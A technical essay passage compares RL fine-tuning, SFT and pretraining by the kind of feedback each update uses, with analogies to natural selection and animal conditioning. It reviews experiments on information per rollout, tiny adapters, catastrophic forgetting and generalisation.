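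The word "corrects" could mislead, because an RL update also changes the probabilities of untried outputs. In the three-answer example, sampling A with a baseline of 0.1 changes the logits by $(-0.03, 0.02, 0.01)$ times the step size. If B were the right answer instead of C, sampling A with the same baseline would give the same update, but the cross-entropy update would change from $(-0.7, -0.2, 0.9)$ to $(-0.7, 0.8, -0.1)$.

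A practical test is therefore whether the update would have been different if an untried output had had different consequences. It would in pretraining but not in RL with a checker. The answer is also no for natural selection, since an organism that never existed cannot affect the next generation, however well it would have survived. Similarly, if a pigeon never pecks a second key, reinforcement cannot depend on what that key would have delivered. A pathwise gradient is an intermediate case, because it depends on the rewards of outputs very close to the one tried but not on those of outputs further away.

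The conclusion follows in full only if feedback is the one thing that matters when classifying training. If feedback is just one sensible basis for comparison, RL fine-tuning resembles natural selection in that respect and perhaps in no other. The first premise is the most disputed, because several writers classify training on a different basis.

### Whether a gradient step is a mutation

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro class language models as Darwinian creatures, the lowest level of Dennett's tower. They want to resolve a dispute over whether language models refute Noam Chomsky's theory of an innate universal grammar. Some researchers argue that they do, because the models acquire grammar without built-in rules.

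Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that this argument confuses maturation, learning and evolution. In maturation, an inborn faculty unfolds when a child hears language. Learning is gradual and depends entirely on exposure, as in Skinner's reinforcement. In evolution, populations change across generations through blind variation and environmental selection. If training is evolution, the success of language models is no evidence about whether children learn their language or mature into it.

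Their case rests on parallels with evolution. The population is the space of possible parameter settings. Variation comes first from the random initial parameters and then from training, in which "each gradient descent step represents a small mutation". The corpus is the environment, and prediction error supplies the selection pressure. A model survives if it predicts well and dies otherwise, though they acknowledge that survival and death are metaphors here. RLHF adds a second filter, which they compare to sexual selection.

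A gradient step is not a mutation if mutations must be blind, meaning that their direction does not depend on whether they will help. The environment tests a mutation after it occurs. Pretraining reverses that order. The software compares the prediction with the text, computes a direction that reduces the error, and only then changes the parameters. Normally no later test can reject the change.

The difference is large in practice. About half of all small random changes make the loss worse. In a model with a billion parameters, a random change also points almost entirely in irrelevant directions. Its component along the gradient is typically about 0.003% of its length.

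Training also lacks a population of coexisting, competing variants like the organisms in a species. It holds one parameter setting at a time, and almost none of the possible settings ever exist. A poor early version turns into the next one rather than dying out. Selection does happen when developers compare several trained models and keep the best, but they are then selecting among whole models, not gradient steps.

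A better version of the analogy compares a gradient step to the combined result of mutation and selection. The forum post *Optimisation* lists gradient descent on Atari games as a "selective" process, alongside bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, rejection or real competition. Another replied that one could see it as selecting among all possible small steps according to the local slope of the loss. But the software calculates the best step without trying the others. If that counts as selection, so does any calculation of a best option. The Atari example still fits, because agents that play such games usually learn from the score.

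Another commenter on *Optimisation* looked for variation inside the network, suggesting that the random initial parameters may already contain many weak circuits and that training may strengthen the useful ones. A different commenter disputed one piece of evidence for this, the claim that most parameters are zero after training. Even if the account is right, backpropagation calculates which circuits to strengthen and does not have to test them one by one.

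Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's point about linguistics could still hold without the evolutionary label. Language models are trained on far more words than children hear, and their architecture adds biases of its own, as they also observe. Either fact weakens the inference from models to children, whatever one calls the training process.

### Timescale, populations and the source of the output

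Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. The paper begins with how training differs from human learning. Training and use are separate phases, pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees, and fine-tuning on one skill can ruin another. People can learn from an explanation or a handful of examples, and so can a model when these are in its prompt.

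On this view, evolution slowly compressed ancestral experience into DNA, much as pretraining compresses text into parameters. Buckman himself has doubts about the comparison, because large models have more parameters than human DNA could hold, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, quantifies the first doubt. It puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, and estimates that natural selection gained only a handful of bits per generation. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome.

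The comparison also depends on how much brains learn within a lifetime, which is disputed. Steven Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11's forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), writes that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, including the brain's architecture and its reward function. If so, evolution corresponds to the developers' choice of architecture and training method, and pretraining is closer to learning within a lifetime. Byrnes adds that another school of thought, which includes Steven Pinker, gives lifetime learning less importance.

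Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so in most species only genetic changes pass information to the next generation. Pretraining has no such loss, because each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

Buckman's comparison and the first premise are about different questions. The comparison distinguishes the process that builds a learner from the process that takes place inside the finished learner. Either process, the slow outer one or the fast inner one, can work by trial and error or by gradients. The comparison may therefore be useful for some predictions even if feedback is the better basis for classifying updates.

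Timescale alone is a poor criterion for classifying training. Evolution can be fast, since bacteria can evolve resistance within days. Pretraining and SFT use the same loss, but pretraining may cover trillions of tokens and SFT a few thousand examples, so classifying them by timescale would separate two processes that learn in the same way. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro report that a person reading continuously would need about 2,855 years to finish GPT-3's training text. This figure measures how much data training used, but not how each update used it.

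A population is not a reliable sign either. Natural selection needs several variants to exist at the same time, but a single animal can try actions one after another. ES scores a population of models, while GRPO scores a group of outputs from one model.

A more serious alternative is to sort training by whether the learner produced the output that receives feedback (whether training is on-policy). Sorting by source can group methods differently from sorting by feedback. For example, on-policy distillation over the whole vocabulary uses the student's own text and gives corrections for every token. DPO uses recorded text and provides only a judgement of each pair.

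A full description of training must include both the source of the samples, which determines which situations receive corrections, and the feedback, which determines what a correction contains. In natural selection and reinforcement, organisms usually produce the variants themselves and receive only the consequences. RL with a checker shares both features, while pretraining shares neither.

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement in animals | ES | RL with a checker | Pretraining |
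|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the process tries | Organisms | Actions | Copies of the model | Outputs | Nothing |
| The consequences of untried alternatives affect the update | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The learner produces what receives feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several variants exist at once | Yes | No | Yes | Often | No |
| The update uses derivatives inside the learner | No | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |

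### Different updates with the same average

Suppose a population contains organisms of types A, B and C in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and C leaves 10% more offspring than the others. After one generation, the proportions have changed by about $(-0.0069, -0.0020, 0.0089)$. The average REINFORCE update in the three-answer example is $(-0.07, -0.02, 0.09)$, which has the same ratios. In each case, the change for an option is proportional to its current share times the amount by which it does better than average. (Selection changes the proportions directly, while REINFORCE changes the logits.)

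The resemblance comes from the Price equation, which biologists use to analyse how the average of a trait changes in a population. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the part of the change that is due to selection as

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the trait and $w$ is relative fitness. The score-function gradient is also a covariance, between the reward and the score vector. Both are zero when all the variants do equally well, which supports grouping RL fine-tuning with natural selection.

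But Frank uses the same equation to connect selection to gradient descent in general. The covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness with respect to it. For example, suppose that trait values of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common and have relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The variance is 2/3 and the slope is 0.5, so the average trait rises by 1/3, from 2 to 2.33. In gradient descent, a step size takes the place of the variance. Frank's general law for any update is

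$$\Delta\bar\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

Here $f$ is usually the slope of performance, $M$ rescales the movement, $b$ represents effects such as momentum, and $\xi$ is random noise. The law covers natural selection, Bayesian updating, Newton's method and Adam.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove a closer correspondence for neural networks. Their procedure has no population. It takes a single network, adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each parameter, and accepts the mutated network with probability

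$$\min\big(1,\, e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}\big)$$

where $\Delta U$ is the increase in the loss and $\beta$ sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful mutations. As the mutations become very small, the parameters follow gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus random noise. Averaging over many runs removes the noise. Their simulations found a similar correspondence for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

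Buckman's general objection, made in a footnote, is that under certain assumptions the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness, and backpropagation is just a far more efficient way to compute that change. If natural selection and backpropagation produce the same update on average, it is unclear why they should count as two kinds of learning.

The assumptions are strong for real organisms. One is that the measure of fitness is fixed, but an organism's fitness often depends on what other organisms do. Whitelam and colleagues also note that more elaborate procedures, with communicating populations or mutations of the network's structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

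Even where the averages agree exactly, they leave out the difference described in the first premise. The average REINFORCE update covers every output the model might sample, weighted by its probability. A real update covers only the outputs sampled and leaves the rest untried. For a one-token answer, the Dynamic Fine-Tuning update equals the REINFORCE average, although the model samples nothing. If equal averages made two processes the same kind of learning, this form of supervised training would count as learning by trial.

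Learning by trial takes many mutations to follow the direction that lowers the loss, which backpropagation computes in one pass. The number can be calculated for the strictest version of Whitelam and colleagues' procedure, which accepts a mutation only if the loss does not rise. With $d$ parameters, each mutation moves the network by an average of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ in the direction that lowers the loss and adds random movement with a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d/2}$. If the gradient stayed constant, the useful movement would equal the random movement after about $\pi d$ mutations, or just over three billion for a network with a billion parameters.

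The objection does limit what the classification can show. With small enough steps and enough samples, two methods with the same average update produce nearly the same model, so knowing how training gets its information is not enough to predict that the trained models will differ.

Frank also provides some support for the first premise. He describes his law as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, and a structure that fits every update cannot be used to distinguish kinds of learning. To distinguish them, he places methods on a spectrum according to how they gather information, from calculating slopes at a single parameter vector to comparing a population of parameter vectors. This spectrum differs from a classification by feedback on outputs. REINFORCE calculates its score vectors at a single parameter vector, so Frank's spectrum would seem to put it closer to pretraining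 than to ES.

### What animals learn besides a reward

Premise 2 would be false if it described everything an animal gets from an experience. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes that a language model trained on outcome rewards may write tens of thousands of tokens and learn only about one bit of information from the result. A pass-or-fail reward can carry at most one bit, and it carries 0.47 bits on average if the model succeeds 10% of the time. Patel argues that animals extract far more because they learn to model the world from what they observe.

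Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had said something similar in the interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that animals have two basic processes, one for prediction and one for control by trial and error. He argued that supervised learning does not occur in nature, because animals see what happens but do not get examples of what they should do. When Patel brought up skills that people have to copy from their elders, such as hunting seals in the Arctic, Sutton accepted the example but called such copying a small addition to prediction and trial and error.

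The premise is consistent with this if it covers only reinforcement as a process, not everything animals do. A rat that turns left and finds food becomes more likely to turn left. If it also smells food on the right, the smell may change where it goes next, but not by reinforcing an action it took.

The premise also does not require the feedback to be a single number. Touching a hot stove has many consequences, including where it hurts and what kind of pain it is, but they all follow from the action taken. An animal that works out what another action would have done is using a model of the world as well as reinforcement.

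The word "conditioning" is too broad for this argument, though, because it covers both Pavlov's experiments and Skinner's. In Pavlov's, the food that follows the bell shows the dog what it should have expected, whatever it did expect. This feedback is instructive, as in pretraining. Godfrey-Smith separates learning correlations from learning by reward for a similar reason. The conclusion should therefore be that pretraining is not reinforcement, rather than that it is not conditioning.

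Language models can have the same two sources of information. An agent that writes a command may get back a detailed error message, which it can use to write the next one. The standard RL update, however, uses only the final reward and does not train the model to predict the message. Patel suggests that the closest equivalent to animal learning would be to fine-tune the model on everything it observes, but says researchers have told him that the simplest way to do this works poorly. Such training would add a prediction loss to the reward, and the two parts of the update would use different kinds of feedback.

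### Calculated changes inside the network

A critic of premise 3 could object that the RL update is directed while selection is blind, because RL fine-tuning calculates how every parameter affects the probability of a sampled output and natural selection does nothing comparable. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* describes both natural selection and gradient descent as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters", but treats this calculation as a major difference between them. For each batch of text, gradient descent works out how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each parameter had been slightly different.

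That description fits pretraining. In RL with a checker, the calculation makes it much easier to repeat a success or avoid a failure, but the model has to produce the success first.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "blind". It can mean that nobody plans the mechanism a process produces, which is true of natural selection, RL fine-tuning and pretraining alike. It can also mean that the process does not use the connection between parameters and outputs. Natural selection and ES are blind in this sense, but RL fine-tuning is not. Premise 3 relies on a third sense, that the process has to try an output to find out how good it is. RL with a checker is blind in this sense, although a pretrained model's attempts are usually far better than random ones.

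The third premise still holds when either part of GRPO is replaced. With ES in place of backpropagation, training still needs some attempts to score better than others. But if backpropagation stays and cross-entropy on the right answer replaces the checker, training no longer needs any attempts. So the need for attempts comes from the reward, not from how the software changes the parameters.

The objection still means that RL fine-tuning can't be equated with natural selection, although the two share a kind of feedback. In natural selection, the variants themselves survive and reproduce, whereas in RL fine-tuning, the software uses the rollouts to calculate a change to the model and then usually discards them, even the successful ones.

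### A corpus as the verdict of the world

SFT and pretraining use the same loss, so papers that present SFT as reinforcement learning challenge premise 4. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026), for example, describes SFT as an off-policy RL algorithm whose advantage is always 1. But a constant advantage carries no information, so the model learns from the teacher's choice of outputs.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, make the stronger claim that SFT also learns an implicit reward for every token. They prove that the SFT objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They recover the implicit rewards from the trained model and use them for further training with a version of REINFORCE. The resulting models did better than the original SFT models in tests of instruction following.

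Their result is compatible with premise 4. In SFT, the demonstrations come first, and any reward inferred from them depends on what they contain. The later REINFORCE stage, by contrast, updates the model using only the values of the outputs tried. The two stages therefore use different kinds of feedback, even though the second stage's reward comes from the first.

Wu and colleagues rewrote the SFT gradient as a policy gradient, but they say this RL description "serves solely as a theoretical lens", and their method runs as ordinary SFT. Zhu and colleagues have to replace the model's own outputs with recorded ones before they can derive their lower bound on expected reward.

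Patel challenges the premise by arguing that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL." On this view, each episode lasts one token. The model guesses the next token, and its reward depends on how well it predicted the one in the corpus.

Sutton rejected a similar suggestion in the interview. He said that a prediction in pretraining does not influence the tokens that follow, and that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. Both views of the token are partly right, because it is an event to predict during pretraining, but when people use the model, the same predicted probabilities determine what it writes.

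Sutton's reply is about whether the model acts on the world. A more direct reply is that shortening an episode to one token does not change the feedback from an instruction to an evaluation. The three-answer example has only one step, yet its RL and cross-entropy updates use different information. If the model actually guessed each token and received a reward for a match, that would be a form of reinforcement pretraining.

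In a more careful version of Patel's view, the model tries a whole set of probabilities rather than a single token. The prediction $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ then receives one score, a loss of $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$, much as a rollout receives one reward. But the pretraining update uses the formula for the loss as well as its value. Given the formula, one can work out from 2.30 that C came next, and so how every other prediction would have scored. If the same number came from an unknown rule, the learner would have to try other predictions and compare their scores.

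Premise 4 needs one qualification, because the observed token determines how every alternative prediction would have scored, but not whether another continuation would have been good to write.

### The claim that survives

The argument holds for individual updates, as long as it is only about feedback. An update from a black-box reward depends on the consequences of outputs the model tried. Natural selection likewise depends on the organisms that lived, and reinforcement depends on the actions an animal took. A pretraining update depends on the observed token and a known loss, which together determine the score of every possible prediction. Its closest counterpart in animals is learning which event follows another.

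When an update combines a reward with a cross-entropy loss, sorting by feedback classifies each term separately. "Gradient descent" describes how the parameters move once the software has a slope, whether the slope came from comparing attempts or from differentiating a known loss. Where the output came from and how the update changes the learner are separate questions. Sorting by feedback also doesn't imply that RL fine-tuning is evolution or that feedback is the only correct basis for classification.

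## What differs in the trained models

Only experiments can show whether different feedback leads to different trained models. The experiments are hard to interpret because RL fine-tuning and SFT usually differ in both the feedback and the source of the training text. Either difference could explain a gap between the resulting models.

### How many bits a rollout can supply

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that a policy-gradient method learns roughly one bit per rollout, regardless of the rollout's length. This estimate helps explain an experiment with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 adapter, the thinnest possible, trains only 8,192 numbers for it.

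A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab trained one on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so at one bit per rollout the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. The adapter had almost ten times that many parameters, and it reached the same accuracy as training the full model. In supervised training, by contrast, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

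The estimate has a short proof. The update $G$ for one rollout is the score vector times the advantage $\hat{A}$. Given the current model, the score vector depends only on the sampled text, so anything $G$ reveals about an unknown reward function $R$ must come through the advantage:

$$I(G; R) \le H(\hat{A})$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that $G$ reveals about $R$, and $H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the advantage. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. The bound applies to policy gradients, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that an RL method that also learned to predict its observations could get much more information from each episode.

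A pass-or-fail reward supplies a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model passes with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A rollout graded pass or fail supplies 1 bit of information at a pass rate of $p = 0.5$ but only 0.08 bits at $p = 0.01$, so about 12 rollouts on the harder problem supply as much information as one on the easier problem. An untrained model guessing one token has a pass rate of roughly 1 in 100,000. At that rate a rollout supplies 0.0002 bits, while naming the right token would supply 16.6 bits.

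The gap is much smaller when there are few options. Suppose the probabilities in the three-answer example, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, are each answer's true chance of being right. Telling the model the right answer then provides 1.16 bits of information on average, while grading one sampled guess provides 0.81.

Toby Ord extends this count to computation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that an hour of RL offers the model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits, and about 3 for most of pretraining, because the model can already predict much of the text. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token if it comes after 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 if it comes after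 a million.

As a check, Ord compares the size of GPT-4 with its training data. He takes it to have a trillion parameters, which could hold about 30 trillion bits, or 3 bits for each of 10 trillion training tokens. This assumes that nearly every digit of every parameter can store information. Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would store only 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining would still supply 2,000 times as much information per token as RL with 10,000-token rollouts, and 200,000 times as much as RL with million-token rollouts.

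These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that a higher limit does not guarantee more learning. Rewards for partial success could also raise RL's limit. He still predicts from the gap that RL will deepen the skills developers train directly but bring fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

### Mathematics with 13 trained parameters

If a reward supplies so little information, a very small change to the model might be enough to store what it teaches. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with an adapter called TinyLoRA:

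$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original weights, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share, so 13 numbers can change weights throughout the network.

The main comparison trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems. The RL runs used GRPO with four rollouts per problem, three passes through the data and a reward for an exactly matching answer. The SFT runs used next-token prediction on worked solutions. For each adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and kept the best, averaged over three random seeds. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

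| Trained parameters | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

SFT did best with at least a million trained parameters.

Thirteen parameters were probably enough because the model needed only a small change. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the necessary knowledge and had to alter only its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. The low information content of the reward does not explain the result, because 90,000 rollouts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, while 13 parameters at 16 bits each hold only 208.

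The starting accuracy of 76% is also uncertain. Another table in the same paper, which includes baselines from earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and a 13-parameter RL version, trained on harder problems, at 91.8%. That is a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15. The untrained model's score therefore seems to depend heavily on the test procedure. If so, part of the larger gain may have come from learning to present answers in the form the checker required.

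This problem affects results on harder tests less. Training 196 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 53.2, close to the 55.2 from full training. Those runs all used GRPO, so they provide no evidence about SFT. Llama models improved less than Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues say Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and they limit their claims to mathematics.

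They also note that their SFT was off-policy and that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. The comparison changed both the source of the text and the feedback. One could separate the two by training the same 13-parameter adapter with cross-entropy on fresh, correct solutions from the model itself. If it reached 91%, the source of the text would explain the gap.

The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that RL with a small parameter budget often does poorly because the reward is sparse. Its method first trains a teacher with no limit on parameters, then transfers the result to a small TinyLoRA student by on-policy distillation, which gives the student feedback on every token. If tiny adapters work well with dense feedback, their success cannot depend on sparse feedback. However, the teacher also provides better targets than a set of worked solutions, so this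 is not a clean test either.

### Whether a few relevant bits can beat many irrelevant ones

The bit count doesn't account for what the bits are about. Most tokens in a worked solution reflect choices of wording that have no effect on the answer, while every bit of a correctness reward concerns correctness. Ord concedes a version of this point, noting that much internet text has little value to a user. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that when the model samples many solutions, the features that correlate with reward accumulate in the update and the rest cancel, whereas SFT fits all the features because it has no reward to mark which ones matter.

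A more relevant signal is not enough to give RL the advantage over SFT. Suppose a 1,000-token solution supplies one bit per token, and only ten tokens decide whether it is correct. SFT then receives ten relevant bits, and RL receives at most one. For RL to do better, the other 990 bits must harm the SFT model, for instance by using up the capacity of a small adapter or by pulling the model towards somebody else's style. Running out of capacity is plausible with 13 parameters but much less so with 8 billion.

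The reply is also harder to defend when RL is compared with SFT on the model's own successes. If a model learns more through RL than through SFT from the same rollouts, the number of relevant bits cannot be the whole reason, because both methods use the same text and the same checks. A score-function update also contains a term for every irrelevant token, and those terms cancel only on average. On a fresh batch, the gradient of cross-entropy on the correct rollouts has the same direction as the REINFORCE gradient without a baseline. Any advantage of RL must therefore come from using the failed rollouts or from sampling new rollouts as the model changes.

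The reply does explain why RL can improve a pretrained model quickly but could not teach a model a language from nothing. A small correction to existing abilities may take few bits of information, whereas learning vocabulary, grammar and facts takes a great many.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Training on a new task often damages older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much RL and SFT forget at the same level of new skill. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Because gentler training settings reduce both forgetting and learning, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method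 reached. RL left the older abilities nearly unchanged. SFT weakened them considerably, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp decline in older abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. They trained a small network to classify images of digits as even or odd, and measured what it forgot about images of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions gave perfect accuracy. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, and 71% in the language models. The size and sparsity of the parameter changes did not predict forgetting consistently.

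Shenfeld and colleagues used this setting to test directly whether the reward itself protects old skills. They calculated which perfectly accurate output distribution was closest to the original model and used it as the target for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did under RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Neither SFT run used a reward in its updates, so a model can keep its old skills without one.

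The three-answer example shows how a target can be closer to the original model than the distribution RL finds. Suppose B and C are both correct and the model starts with probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The closest accurate distribution keeps B and C in their original ratio of 2 to 1. But the average REINFORCE update raises B's logit twice as fast as C's, because the model samples B twice as often. If training follows that average in very small steps, the ratio grows to about 14 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. The divergence from the original model is then 2.71, compared with 2.62 for the closest distribution at that accuracy. SFT on a dataset that contains only C would move the model much further.

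This result does not depend on the reward being a black box. A developer who knew that B and C were both right could instead minimise the differentiable loss $-\log(p_B + p_C)$. Gradient descent on this loss always moves the model in the same direction as gradient ascent on expected reward, so the model would follow the same path to the same 14-to-1 ratio, without sampling. In this example, RL stays close to the original model because its objective rewards either right answer, while training on a label that counts only one of them as right pulls the model away.

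*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a related result for a simple classifier with a linear network and a one-token output. SFT can cause forgetting even when every demonstration has the right meaning, because it also fits the new task's preferred style, which shifts the boundary between meanings. RL avoids this if training follows the exact gradient and the model starts with no preference between equally correct answers. The second condition is needed because a small initial preference grows, as the 14-to-1 ratio shows.

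In larger models, nobody can calculate the closest distribution, so sampling from the current model is the practical way to stay near it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) investigated which part of RL matters. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the arithmetic game Countdown. The SFT data were correct responses from a larger Llama model. Each table cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points.

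| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

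REINFORCE, which here had no baseline, learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little, so the advantage mainly affected how much the models learned. Removing GRPO's penalty for drift also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy methods forgot less whether or not they pushed down wrong answers. Their finding and the REINFORCE result count against a rival explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025), that RL forgets less because of how it computes advantages.

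Chen and colleagues then kept the cross-entropy loss and varied the text. SFT on correct responses that the original model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote new responses at the start of each epoch, SFT caused mild forgetting or none, and its accuracy matched or beat that of ordinary SFT. Of the comparisons of RL and SFT, this one comes closest to separating the two explanations, and its results support the explanation based on the source of the text. A checker still chose which responses to keep, so the experiment did not remove the reward entirely.

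Training on the original model's own responses causes severe forgetting, which is hard to explain if distance from the original model on the new task determines how much a model forgets. A perfect fit to all the original model's correct responses would keep B and C in their original ratio, which is the accurate distribution closest to the original. One possible explanation is that real datasets contain only a few responses per question. A model that sees only B for one question and only C for another, over several passes, may memorize each response. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

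Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how the model represents old and new skills. In a simulation with one bell-shaped distribution, the objective corresponding to RL caused slightly more forgetting than the one for SFT, with losses of 0.70 and 0.64 at the same gain. With two separate peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, RL caused less forgetting. It moved the new peak and left the old one nearly intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old one. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the second case, but acknowledge that the role of on-policy text still needs a theory.

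Evolution strategies also use only the value of a reward, yet *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports that they cause models to lose old skills. A black-box reward therefore does not protect those skills by itself.

### Generalising to new versions of a task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares SFT and RL on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and on visual navigation in the V-IRL environment. It tests the trained models on versions of the tasks with different rules or a different appearance. RL with an outcome reward generalised to the new versions, while models trained with SFT appeared to memorise the training rules and did badly when the rules changed. RL also made the models better at recognising what was in the images, although the reward depended only on the final outcome.

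These RL runs started from a model that had already been through SFT, which the paper finds necessary to stabilise the output format. The experiment therefore compares more SFT with a switch to RL, and does not show that RL without prior SFT generalises better. The result also does not conflict with Ord's prediction of narrow gains, because adapting to a new rule in the same card game is a much smaller step than gaining a skill that was never trained.

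The black-box reward could help here because it accepts any output that works. Training on a demonstration rewards the model for copying its wording as well, and if the rule never changes, the training doesn't teach the model to distinguish the rule from the wording. On-policy text could also help because it trains the model on the situations that its own choices create, including its mistakes.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) examines the training data as an explanation and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples for models that handle both images and text. It also cites evidence that, in relatively small models, SFT on text from a stronger model can outperform RL in reasoning. This kind of SFT still uses ordinary cross-entropy, so the gap cannot be a fixed property of the loss. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which improved SFT on mathematics by reweighting its tokens,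 supports the same conclusion.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison while training models to reason more briefly. It uses the same reward-free loss on two kinds of text. In one version, the current model keeps supplying new examples. In the other, the model trains for an epoch on a fixed dataset, and this procedure runs seven times to match 350 steps of the first version. Reasoning quickly became shorter and accuracy held up with new examples, whereas with fixed datasets the reasoning shortened only modestly and accuracy fell substantially.

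The paper concludes that most of the benefit of RL for this purpose comes from on-policy text, rather than from a complex objective or a carefully shaped reward. This result covers accuracy and length, but not generalisation to new rules. To settle whether the same holds for generalisation, the card-game experiment would need a third group, trained by cross-entropy on fresh, correct solutions from the current model. A fourth group could train on its own text, with a teacher providing a full set of target probabilities. If both groups generalised as well as RL, a black-box reward would be unnecessary.

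### Sparse changes to the parameters

Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) that RL fine-tuning changes a smaller subnetwork of the model than SFT does. A sparse update leaves most weights exactly as they were. The 13-parameter result is different, because a TinyLoRA update can change every weight in the matrices it adapts even though it has few adjustable numbers.

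Numerical rounding could produce some of the sparsity. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, and a weight must move by half that distance before its stored value changes. That takes about 60 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction, or about six steps of 0.00001. A method with a lower learning rate would therefore appear to change fewer weights, whatever feedback it used.

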